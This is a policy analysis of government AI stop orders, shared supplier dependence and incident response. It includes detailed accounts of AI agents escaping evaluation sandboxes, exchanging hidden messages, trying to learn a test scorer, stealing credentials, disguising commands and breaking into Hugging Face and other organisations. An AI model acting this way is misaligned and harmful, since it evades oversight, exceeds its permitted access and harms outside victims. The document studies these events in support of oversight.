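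Independent specialists would periodically test the procedures, including whether a model could resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The tests are useful only if the specialists are willing to fail a company. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, according to CalMatters. The panel therefore suggests that the state should license auditors and consider assigning them to companies instead of letting companies choose.

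Some of the proposed powers would apply well before an emergency. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. That power is much broader than a stop order, and someone might reasonably support an emergency power to halt a runaway system but oppose giving the state a say in how companies do research.

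By late November none of this was law. Saxena reports that Newsom's administration had drafted legislation and that Newsom wanted it passed within 30 days, before he left office. Legislators were due to return on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly in January, so the proposal could still pass if legislators miss the 30-day deadline.

Congress may also limit what California can do. Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would as introduced stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. A state that could not require reports or audits would find it harder to know when to order a stop, even though stop orders are not on that list. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, has since proposed keeping state laws that are more protective than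 the federal rules. Lieu also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

### Planning for the whole country

A stop order deals with one company's system. If several services fail together, someone also has to decide which ministry leads, which services to restore first and what to tell the public. China's planning for such decisions covers AI. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 includes AI among the risks for which officials must prepare, and Chinese guidelines sort AI incidents by severity. Chinese emergency law generally sorts events this way and passes the more serious ones to higher tiers of government. This helps in a multi-system incident because local officials already know when higher tiers must get involved.

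Chinese emergency management has four phases: prevention, warning, response and recovery. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a paper on how China could apply them to advanced AI, finds the first two the least developed. It proposes strengthening them with frontier safety policies, the written commitments that some AI developers already use. Developers would test models for dangerous capabilities before release and apply safeguards chosen in advance for each level of danger. If China adopted this, a test result could trigger protective measures before any incident occurred. But testing a single model reveals little about how many organisations will connect it to their own systems.

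Some Australians have argued for a similar national plan. Australia has a particular reason to want one because the AI companies whose agents may reach its public services are mostly abroad. An order from the Australian government might have had little effect on OpenAI when an agent reached the Medicare portal, but Australian officials could decide in advance who may take the portal offline and how patients would then make claims.

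RAND in 2025 and Chatham House in 2026 also called for arranging the response in advance. In the RAND report, Somani and colleagues urged governments and developers to agree on what counts as loss of control, how a warning reaches people who can act on it, and which containment measures to have ready. These arrangements would help even in a country where no authority can order a stop. Where an authority has that power, they could save officials from having to search for the right engineer during an incident.

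### Abuse, false alarms and the proposed safeguards

Opponents doubt that the government would use the power well. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, writes in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that he thinks it very unlikely that officials could immediately use such a law to solve a cyber intrusion. He thinks they are "far more likely" to use it wrongly or create problems nobody anticipated.

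He is probably right about the first minutes, when a developer with automatic shutdown can act long before the secretary has consulted anyone. But an incident can last for days, and a company may refuse to stop or may restart too early, so a government that took six hours to act could still be useful. However, the bill does not specify when an order lapses or what a company must show before it may switch the system back on.

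A false alarm could do great harm. Suppose a dozen services that use the same AI model fail one morning, and officials blame the model and order it shut down. The real cause is a fault in a cloud region, and a thousand other companies lose a working tool in the middle of an outage. Under H.R. 9917, the developer would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would have five days to answer. The order would stay in effect in the meantime, and if the secretary did not answer, the request would count as denied. The developer could also go to a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill offers no compensation to customers who lost the service.

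Supporters have a fair reason for keeping the order in force during an appeal. If a company could suspend an order by contesting it, it would have a strong incentive to do so, and the dangerous system would keep running. A smaller first step is better protection against a false alarm than suspending the order during an appeal. Slowing a model, or suspending the accounts involved in an incident, does far less harm than a full shutdown if officials turn out to be wrong. H.R. 9917 encourages this by requiring proportionality, and California does so by requiring that full shutdown come last. The federal bill would be safer if it also required the secretary to ask, before each order, what else depends on the model. The current draft requires the secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules on shutdown capability, but the emergency provision does not repeat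 that requirement.

Deliberate abuse needs different safeguards. A president might want to punish a company that had criticised the government, and threatening an order could be enough to do it. The secretary would have to consult two colleagues, but both also serve the president, so they are more likely to catch a technical mistake than to resist political pressure. The report to Congress and the right to go to court offer more independence, but both would come after the order. Under the bill, freedom of information laws would not cover the non-public information that companies submit, which could make it hard for outsiders to judge whether the grounds for an order were real. An order that expired after a few days unless a judge renewed it would be harder to misuse, and would still allow a quick stop.

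Thierer also warns that companies may do the minimum the law requires and then stop competing on safety, which would create "a sort of false baseline". That could happen if CISA's rules amounted to a checklist. The stop order itself poses less of this risk, because a company that avoids incidents never receives one. Reason also calls the bill a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident, but the copy of the text on Lieu's website is stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

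## The case for reducing shared dependence before a crisis

A developer that acts first and an official who can order a stop both have to decide quickly, usually with poor information. People who want to reduce shared dependence think these decisions will often be late or wrong. A hospital that can already book appointments another way doesn't need to wait for either of them. Supporters would therefore spend money beforehand on systems that fail separately, recover fast and degrade safely, becoming slower or simpler instead of stopping.

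The best argument for this view is that the same preparation helps against an attack, a faulty update and a runaway group of agents. It helps even when the model is a downloaded copy that neither its developer nor a government can switch off. It also makes the other approaches safer, because shutting down a model does less harm if the thousand companies using it have a fallback.

### Normal accidents and the reply to them

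The American sociologist Charles Perrow gave this view a theoretical basis in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his study of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. They concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply.

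Perrow thought that accidents like this arise where a system has two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that the system's parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot readily see. Tight coupling means that one step follows quickly from another, with little chance to pause the process or substitute something else. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a cancelled lecture can move to next week, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. In a system with both properties, small faults will sometimes combine in a way nobody expected and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

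Charles Perrow expected some accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems even under good management. Extra safety devices add parts, which can interact in new ways. Complexity and tight coupling also call for opposite kinds of organisation. People close to a complex system need freedom to improvise, while a tightly coupled system needs central control and rehearsed responses. In *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), Perrow argued for breaking up concentrations of people, hazardous materials and economic power so that any one failure would do less damage.

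Normal accident theory fits the bank's fraud filter better than the update that swaps days and months. Card payments time out within seconds, and the filter affects a rival network through the behaviour of frustrated shoppers, which neither company's engineers would see on their screens. The update is a single faulty part with many users, and ordinary testing might have caught it. The theory therefore supports loosening the links between systems more than it supports diversifying suppliers.

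Researchers at Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied that some organisations manage both properties at once. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, which they called high-reliability organisations because serious accidents were rare. These organisations trained staff constantly, kept spare people and equipment, and let staff report their own mistakes without fear of punishment. Senior staff made the decisions in quiet periods, but when the pace rose, whoever knew most about the problem took charge. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, later argued that even Three Mile Island was a failure of management, because a similar valve had stuck open at another American plant in 1977 and the warning had not reached the operators.

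Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the record of US nuclear weapons. He found more close calls than the optimists would have predicted, and some safety measures had themselves caused danger. The debate remains open, partly because nobody has a good way to measure complexity or coupling. The Berkeley researchers' reply is weaker for multi-system incidents, though, because their findings come from stable crews who practised together for years inside one organisation, while a multi-system incident involves strangers in several companies, using software that may have changed last week.

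### How financial supervisors treat critical suppliers

Financial supervisors already act on shared dependence before a crisis. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets supervisors designate technology companies as critical to finance and oversee them directly. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that supervisors start from registers in which banks, insurers and other financial firms list their technology contracts. They then assess how much the financial system relies on each provider and how easily its customers could replace it. A provider may object before its designation becomes final. Supervisors then examine whether designated providers manage their risks well enough to keep their services running.

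The UK's critical third parties regime is similar, except that the Treasury chooses the companies. It designated units of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle from 13 July 2026, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. Three regulators can demand information from them and make and enforce rules, but only for the services they provide to the financial sector. Tech Monitor reports that the companies must run resilience tests and assess themselves regularly. In November the Treasury added five more companies, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, bringing the total to nine, according to Wraight (2026) in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*.

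Cloud providers are therefore supervised in both places, but neither list included a specialist AI company such as OpenAI or Anthropic by early December 2026. CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* reports that the EU had designated 19 firms, and that the official who directs DORA oversight thought AI companies were likely to meet the criteria in future. Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank expected one to join the list "sooner rather than later". Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to AI models through their clouds, so supervisors may indirectly oversee some models.

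This oversight makes a shared supplier more reliable without making anyone less dependent on it. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) describes a survey of 196 UK financial firms. The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79 per cent of the provider relationships that firms reported, and the three largest suppliers of AI models for 54 per cent. Firms considered many of their cloud suppliers highly critical and hard to replace, yet only a minority had tested a plan for leaving. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the figures describe only the firms that took part, and that most of the detailed findings rest on 105 full responses. The percentages also count relationships, so they do not measure how many services would stop if one supplier failed.

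The UK regulators leave that problem to the banks. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) states that regulated firms remain responsible for their own contingency plans. This is reasonable, since only a bank knows which of its services can be down for a day. But a supervisor with every bank's registers can see when they have all chosen the same backup, which no single bank can.

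Oversight is also slow and expensive. The French telecoms company Orange said in Alliancy's *Un an après l'application effective de DORA* that its audit had already lasted a year, with no result expected before February 2027. Orange set up a dedicated team and hired outside lawyers. The work reduced about thirty points of concern to nine, but a yearlong audit would lag far behind an AI developer that releases a new model every few months. In the UK, it is not yet clear how regulators will recover their own costs, and they are taking views until 19 January 2027, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

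### A macro-prudential scheme for AI

A hundred banks can each look sound while all of them hold the same bad loans. An inspector who visits one bank at a time would miss that danger, but macro-prudential regulation tries to catch it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts this kind of regulation to AI, borrowing from Basel III, the international bank rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. The scheme would begin as a voluntary pilot and cover only the AI systems that developers use inside their own companies. These systems often run the most capable models with the least regulation.

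Layer A deals with warnings and response. Company testers, outside researchers and government evaluators would report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and signs that a model was evading oversight to a government coordinator. The coordinator would rank each report by severity and pass it to specialists with responses agreed in advance, such as isolating a network or revoking access. It would also look for patterns across companies. If the same method of bypassing safeguards worked on two developers' models, the coordinator could warn the other developers. To find such patterns, it would track what the developers have in common, including base models, training data, cloud providers and outside tools.

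Layer B sets "safety buffers". A bank must hold more capital against riskier assets, and a developer would similarly have to apply tighter controls to a riskier deployment. Mehta proposes three measures of that risk:

- *Effective Compute-at-Risk* estimates how much harm a misaligned model could spread. It equals C × A × R, where C is the computing power used in training, A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach into other systems. A and R run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems.
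- *Cumulative Red-Team Hours* adds up the hours that experts have spent attacking the model. Each hour counts for less if the tester works for the developer or has limited access to the model.
- *Alignment Robustness Score*, also from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under attack or in unfamiliar conditions.

Mehta gives the example of a hypothetical research agent trained with 3 × 10²⁶ computing operations. With autonomy of 0.70 and reach of 0.15, it scores about 3.2 × 10²⁵, below the 5 × 10²⁵ threshold for the top risk tier. But the developer has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so the coordinator uses the upper estimates of 0.85 and 0.25. This raises the score to 6.4 × 10²⁵ and moves the agent into the top tier, so withholding information leads to stricter controls.

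The same agent has had 1,680 hours of testing, but they count as only 588 of the required 1,000. In-house testers worked 1,200 of those hours, which count as only 360 because those testers have low independence. The agent's robustness score is 0.62, and the top tier requires 0.75. The developer would have to restrict the agent's network connections, stop it from writing to the system that builds the company's products, and add no users or tools until outsiders had evaluated it. These thresholds are illustrative. Mehta would also tighten the requirements when capabilities across the industry rose quickly, and would place the strictest ones on developers whose failure could harm everyone else.

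The scheme is weak on multi-system incidents because Layer B scores models one at a time. Two well-tested models could share a flaw, and only the coordinator's comparisons in Layer A would reveal it. Mehta acknowledges that the measurements needed for those comparisons do not yet exist and that banking took decades to develop its own. The score also depends heavily on training compute, so the bank's small fraud filter would score very low. Once a misaligned system has spread, nobody can do the equivalent of a central bank lending to a failing bank.

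Mehta's proposal that developers write plans for shutting down a model would be useful even without the scores. The plans would be similar to the "living wills" in which large banks set out how to wind them down safely. Mehta argues that writing them would expose hidden dependencies before a crisis. An official considering a stop order would then have a list of the services it would interrupt.

### Designating AI as critical infrastructure

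In August, the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) called on the US government to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector. It wants the sector to include key models, AI companies and supporting industries, with CISA as the lead agency for cyberthreats, according to CyberScoop. The group bases its case on four tests that CISA proposed: the sector is coherent, its disruption would be debilitating, existing rules leave a gap, and coordination would help.

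The strongest argument is the gap in existing rules. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) points out that data centres have no designation of their own, and that no federal agency is responsible for leading a national response to an attack on them. The case is weaker where it groups model developers with data centres, because they fail in different ways and need different help. Officials could also extend the existing US information technology sector instead.

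Designation would achieve less in the United States than in Europe. The EU and UK designate particular companies and supervise them, whereas an American sector designation mainly provides a lead agency and channels for sharing information. The hospital would still depend on one model. The lead agency could make a real difference if it collected registers of who uses which supplier, as European regulators do under DORA, but it would probably need new powers to do so.

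Travis Rosiek of Rubrik, which sells data recovery, supports designation but warns in SC Media that it could become a "compliance ceiling". Thierer has much the same worry about the AI Kill Switch Act. Rosiek wants effort to go into fast recovery because he assumes some attackers will get in. That advice suits his employer's business, but it follows just as well from Perrow's argument.

### What the measures cost

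Organisations can reduce their dependence without waiting for a regulator. The hospital could sign up a second model supplier, so that it can keep managing appointments after a bad update from the first. It would have to connect both models to its systems and test each task on both, because two models may respond differently to the same instructions. It would have to repeat the tests whenever either model changed. Form3, a payments company, goes further and runs on several clouds at the same time. It told The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* that this keeps payments moving when one cloud is disrupted. Keeping the second supplier idle is cheaper, but staff may not discover that the backup doesn't work until they need it. The two suppliers may also rent computers from the same cloud. If thousands of customers switch to the same backup at once, they may overload it and start a cascade.

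A manual fallback mainly takes staff time and sacrifices some quality. The hospital could print the next day's appointments every evening, which is cheap, but the list would miss overnight changes. The bank could replace its fraud filter with a simple rule that approves small payments, and accept some fraud until the filter was working again. Staff have to practise these methods or they will forget them. Practising is harder for a grid operator than for a payroll bureau, because infrastructure runs continuously and, as Thapa and colleagues note, leaves limited windows for testing.

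With staged updates, a developer sends a new version to a few customers, watches for trouble and then sends it to everyone else. The hospital might still have received the wrong dates, but the haulier and the payroll bureau would have been spared. The developer has to run two versions temporarily, and most customers wait longer for improvements. The delay is more serious when the update fixes a security hole that attackers already know about. CNA reports that Denis Beau of the Bank of France has suggested regulators might set deadlines for installing security patches because AI is speeding up the discovery of weaknesses. A deadline of hours would leave little time for stages. But security updates need care too, as CrowdStrike's faulty one showed in July 2024. A sensible compromise is to shorten the stages for urgent patches without skipping them.

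Offline recovery copies are backups that nobody, not even an agent with stolen passwords, can reach or alter through the network. The organisation has to pay for storage and regular practice at restoring them, and when it restores one, it loses any work done since that copy was made. A customer that uses a hosted model can back up its own data and instructions but not the model. To keep a copy of a model, it would need one it can download and run itself. It would have to pay for hardware, and that model may perform worse.

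### Cost and points of attack

The main objection to diversity is that it is expensive and gives attackers more ways in. Each additional supplier adds accounts, passwords and software that somebody has to protect. A small clinic may well be safer with one supplier that employs hundreds of security staff than with two that it has no time to check.

Adding a second supplier can make a service more dependable and its data less safe. With two suppliers, a hospital's appointments stop only if both fail, but an attacker can get patient records by breaking into either one. The hospital can limit this risk by giving the standby supplier no patient data until it needs the service, though switching will then take longer. Manual fallbacks and offline copies add far fewer connections for an attacker to use, so most organisations should start with those. A second live supplier makes more sense for services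 that cannot stop even for an hour, such as card payments.

Cost is a harder problem, because the organisation that pays for a backup gets only part of the benefit. If the bank's backup keeps its payments working, its rival avoids a flood of extra traffic on its network without paying anything. Companies will therefore tend to buy less protection than the public needs. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank of England has told financial institutions to avoid relying on a single provider of critical software. Regulators could make this a requirement for the few services whose failure would spread, and let others, such as the clinic, choose for themselves.

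## Whether developers notice and stop an incident in time

Backups limit the damage from an incident while somebody finds its source and stops it. People who want developers to act first expect them to do both sooner than anyone else could. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented test of this, because the victim, the developer and a team of outside researchers have all published accounts.

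The attack began while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have kept it off the internet and away from other agents. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release, carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells with more safeguards, played a smaller part.

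In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that found a way to exchange messages. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They were trying to pass the test. OpenAI says they were searching for solutions that Hugging Face might host, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked.

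Inside Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected to ExploitGym or a related benchmark (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). The agents also used an account at a storage service that OpenAI does not name, and took control of one customer's application on the cloud platform Modal. OpenAI later reported limited use of four accounts on outside services (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*).

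| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could decide | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to agents misusing a shared internal service | OpenAI's staff, though who had the final say is unclear | A rule that such behaviour means stopping the test |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over the service, rebuilds it and resumes testing | OpenAI's responders and leaders | Leaders did not know that the agents were exchanging messages |
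| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts them off | Hugging Face, for its own network only | An urgent alarm at the weekend |
| 16–18 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an unknown AI agent | OpenAI, for the agents | The knowledge that the agents were its own |
| 19 July | A new alert sounds at OpenAI at 12:03 UTC, and responders begin stopping the test at 17:37 | OpenAI's responders | Tools to halt evaluations quickly |
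| 20–29 July | The two companies match their evidence, and OpenAI shuts down the research model and its relatives | OpenAI | A complete list of the versions still running |

### Warnings inside OpenAI

The first signs appeared in May, when agents in training began leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software. Around 26 May, more than six weeks before the July break-in at Hugging Face, an OpenAI team saw an agent using this improvised message board. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have.

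On 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual traffic. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and recognised that the agents were using the service as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. The alert was probably the best chance to prevent the attack. OpenAI's staff had seen the essential behaviour two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, and the company could have ended the test, which weakens the complaint that developers find out last. The staff may have been misled by the setting, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things.

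A second chance to stop the incident came when the agents' traffic knocked the service out late on 4 July. After finding that agents had gained administrator control, responders took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. On-call staff had identified the message board eight days earlier, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about it or understand its importance. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and just after midnight UTC the agents reached the internet again.

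Rebuilding the service fixed the flaw but did not remove the behaviour the research model had learned, because OpenAI had trained the model during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet. OpenAI later found that such communication between agents had grown more serious over one of the model's training runs.

ExploitGym included 198 tasks that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These made up 22 per cent of the test's 898 tasks but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A developer could also use a pattern like this to predict which agents are most likely to stray, but a regulator or a victim would be unlikely to have the data.

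Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It has since expanded its use of AI monitors that read agents' written reasoning and page staff about severe problems. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. It is also building a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers.

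OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. Such estimates are easier to make in hindsight, and the events of 27 June show that alerting people is not enough. The 30-minute rule is more promising because staff now need a reason to continue rather than a reason to stop. It would probably have required the responders on 27 June to pause the test, since they had confirmed what the agents were doing. That day was a Saturday, and the alerts of 5 and 19 July came on Sundays, so whoever is working at the weekend needs the authority to stop a test.

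### A weekend at Hugging Face

Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), it covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, 44 per cent of them on Saturday 11 July. The count begins with the agents' preparations on outside services. OpenAI dates the agents' first access to Hugging Face's internal data to 04:38 UTC that Saturday. Once they could run their own commands on one worker, they gained administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

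The company had cut off the agents by Monday afternoon, about 58 hours after that first access. (Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* dates the containment to 16 July, but that is when Hugging Face announced the intrusion.) Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the discovery of the attack to an AI system that sorts and connects security signals. But the later timeline shows that several security tools had produced signals during the attack and nobody had raised their priority. Tech Trenches reports that the alert never reached the on-call team. Unlike at Hugging Face, the warning at OpenAI reached a person in time, but that person let the test continue.

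The agents' behaviour may also have made them harder to notice. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write the technical timeline, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was exploring what it could do. An intruder that copies data and leaves services running will prompt fewer user complaints than one that deletes files.

Hugging Face used its authority over its own network to close the flaws, rebuild the affected machines and replace stolen credentials. But only OpenAI could stop the agents themselves by ending its evaluations, which were still running six days later. This supports the case for developers acting first.

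Other developers' safeguards also slowed down the victim, Hugging Face. It tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but they refused to process the attackers' commands because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model it could run on its own machines, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. Developers could arrange exceptions for recognised response teams in advance, but they would need to check requests carefully because an attacker might pose as a victim.

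### Matching two investigations

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know which model had powered the agents. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Even then, neither company realised that they were both investigating the same agents.

OpenAI discovered the connection partly by luck. The alert on 19 July concerned a separate episode in which agents were taking over more of OpenAI's own research systems. Responders needed about five and a half hours to begin stopping the test, and in that time agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved at the outside storage service and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face's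 own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server.

Each company held part of the answer, and once they compared evidence, they worked out the rest in less than a day. A government stop order would not have helped on 16 July, because no official knew which company to send it to. A trusted place to compare technical evidence might have helped. If OpenAI had reported the takeover it found on 5 July to such a place, someone there could have connected it with Hugging Face's announcement.

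Stopping the agents took longer than finding them. In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. Some of the agents active on 19 July used a different model and had regained administrator access with keys that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI's staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work with the research model's family, but on 29 July they found another version still running. Switching off every version took OpenAI nine days, even though the model had never left its own systems. The version found on 29 July handled little traffic, and OpenAI does not link it to any further break-in.

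Most of what is known about OpenAI's decisions comes from OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices, but they studied what the agents did, not how OpenAI responded. They took no fee, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models for their experiments, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They acknowledge that they considered whether the report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. But OpenAI's account includes admissions that a company would be unlikely to invent, such as the one about the advice on 27 June.

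A developer's records may also have gaps. Wijk and colleagues found that agents disguised some of their commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs available to its monitors, but the two findings may concern different records.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

Anthropic found its own incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing old transcripts on 23 July, and the review covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day it had found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

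In each test, Anthropic told the model it had no internet access. The model did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. Neither company knew this until the review. Anthropic accepts that both companies could have read the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

Nobody at Anthropic intervened in any of the three incidents as it happened:

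- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It reached a database with several hundred rows of production data, and continued even after its reasoning had identified the company as real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, without anyone knowing where it came from. By then it had run on 15 systems and sent back a security company's credentials, which the model used to go further.
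- An internal test model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped by itself once it had worked out that the target was real.

The earlier argument for developers relied on their access to the records, but Anthropic had the records for up to three months before it searched them for this kind of behaviour. It then found all three incidents in about a day, so a routine search in the spring would probably have been worthwhile.

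In these three incidents and the attack on Hugging Face, the developer never noticed a break-in at another organisation while it was happening, while the victim did once. Google was slow to confirm the Gemini break-ins that the Mitiga executive described, but that does not show who noticed them first. The problem extends beyond two companies. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, though some may not have harmed an outsider.

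### Pauses once the developer knew

Both companies were quicker to stop work than to notice the problem. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, before it had identified all three incidents. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym altogether on 20 July. Five days later, it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. In August, it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it was preparing to release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

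OpenAI halted work again in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reported that an agent in training had got round an internet restriction on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run, then extended the pause to other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the wider pause to agents that had probed US government websites in the summer. An agent had again got past a limit two months after OpenAI began strengthening its controls.

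These pauses are good evidence that a developer can stop expensive work without being ordered to. OpenAI also gave up expected revenue when it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. But neither company had to switch off a model that hospitals or banks were using at the time. OpenAI reported no effect on customer data or product availability, so the July shutdown mainly disrupted its research.

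Most of these pauses also came after the Hugging Face attack had become public. In early July, when only OpenAI's staff knew that the agents had taken over an internal service, the company resumed testing within two days. It was more cautious later, perhaps because of what it had learned about the agents, or because journalists and legislators were paying attention.

OpenAI admitted its part quickly, telling Hugging Face on the day it found the connection and the public a day later. This carried some legal risk, and the security expert Schneier asked why the authorities were not charging the company under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But Hugging Face already had the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence, so OpenAI could not have counted on staying anonymous. Anthropic's disclosure is a better test of candour because the organisations it contacted had not noticed the break-ins.

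### Incidents missing from the record

Somebody eventually noticed the incident in each of these cases. Hugging Face, a technology company with AI-assisted security monitoring, still needed a weekend to cut off its intruders, and a small clinic might never have noticed them. Incidents that both developers and victims miss do not appear in the published record, so nobody can work out from these cases what share of incidents developers catch.

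The known cases also leave out successes, since a company may never publish an incident in which its staff stopped a stray agent within a minute. This probably makes developers look worse at stopping problems early than they are. The known cases also leave out incidents that developers missed completely, which has the opposite effect, and the two errors may not cancel out. The federal practices that followed in October ask developers to share near misses, which would help with the first error but not the second.

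Comparing companies by the number of incidents they disclose would be a mistake for the same reason. Anthropic found six harmful runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500, but a developer that reviewed nothing would report none. Even Anthropic's figure is a minimum, because it reviewed only cyber evaluations and could count only the break-ins it recognised. Wijk and colleagues faced a similar limit when analysing the attack on Hugging Face. They relied heavily on AI agents, which often made mistakes, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they knew that a small part of the relevant activity was missing.

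METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder. A log would make companies easier to compare, but it can include only the incidents they notice. To measure how many they miss, companies would need to stage a known number of incidents. OpenAI plans to use automated probes to check whether its controls work. If it released a hundred harmless test agents that broke its rules, and published how many its staff stopped and how long they took, outsiders could begin to judge how often OpenAI notices incidents in time.

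## Whether a government stop order could be carried out

If an official had ordered OpenAI's nine-day shutdown of its research model in July, the official would have had to wait for the same engineers to carry it out. Congress can pass a short law giving an official the power to order a shutdown, but the operators of the servers, network and electricity supply would still have to carry it out. In the United States, most of those operators are private companies.

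### An order that a developer obeyed

A US government order has already led a developer to disable two AI models. On 12 June 2026, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a directive to bar all foreign nationals from Claude Mythos 5 and from Claude Fable 5, a version of the same model with more safeguards. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Commerce Department imposed the ban under export control rules in a private letter, Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so it announced the same day that it would disable both models for everyone.

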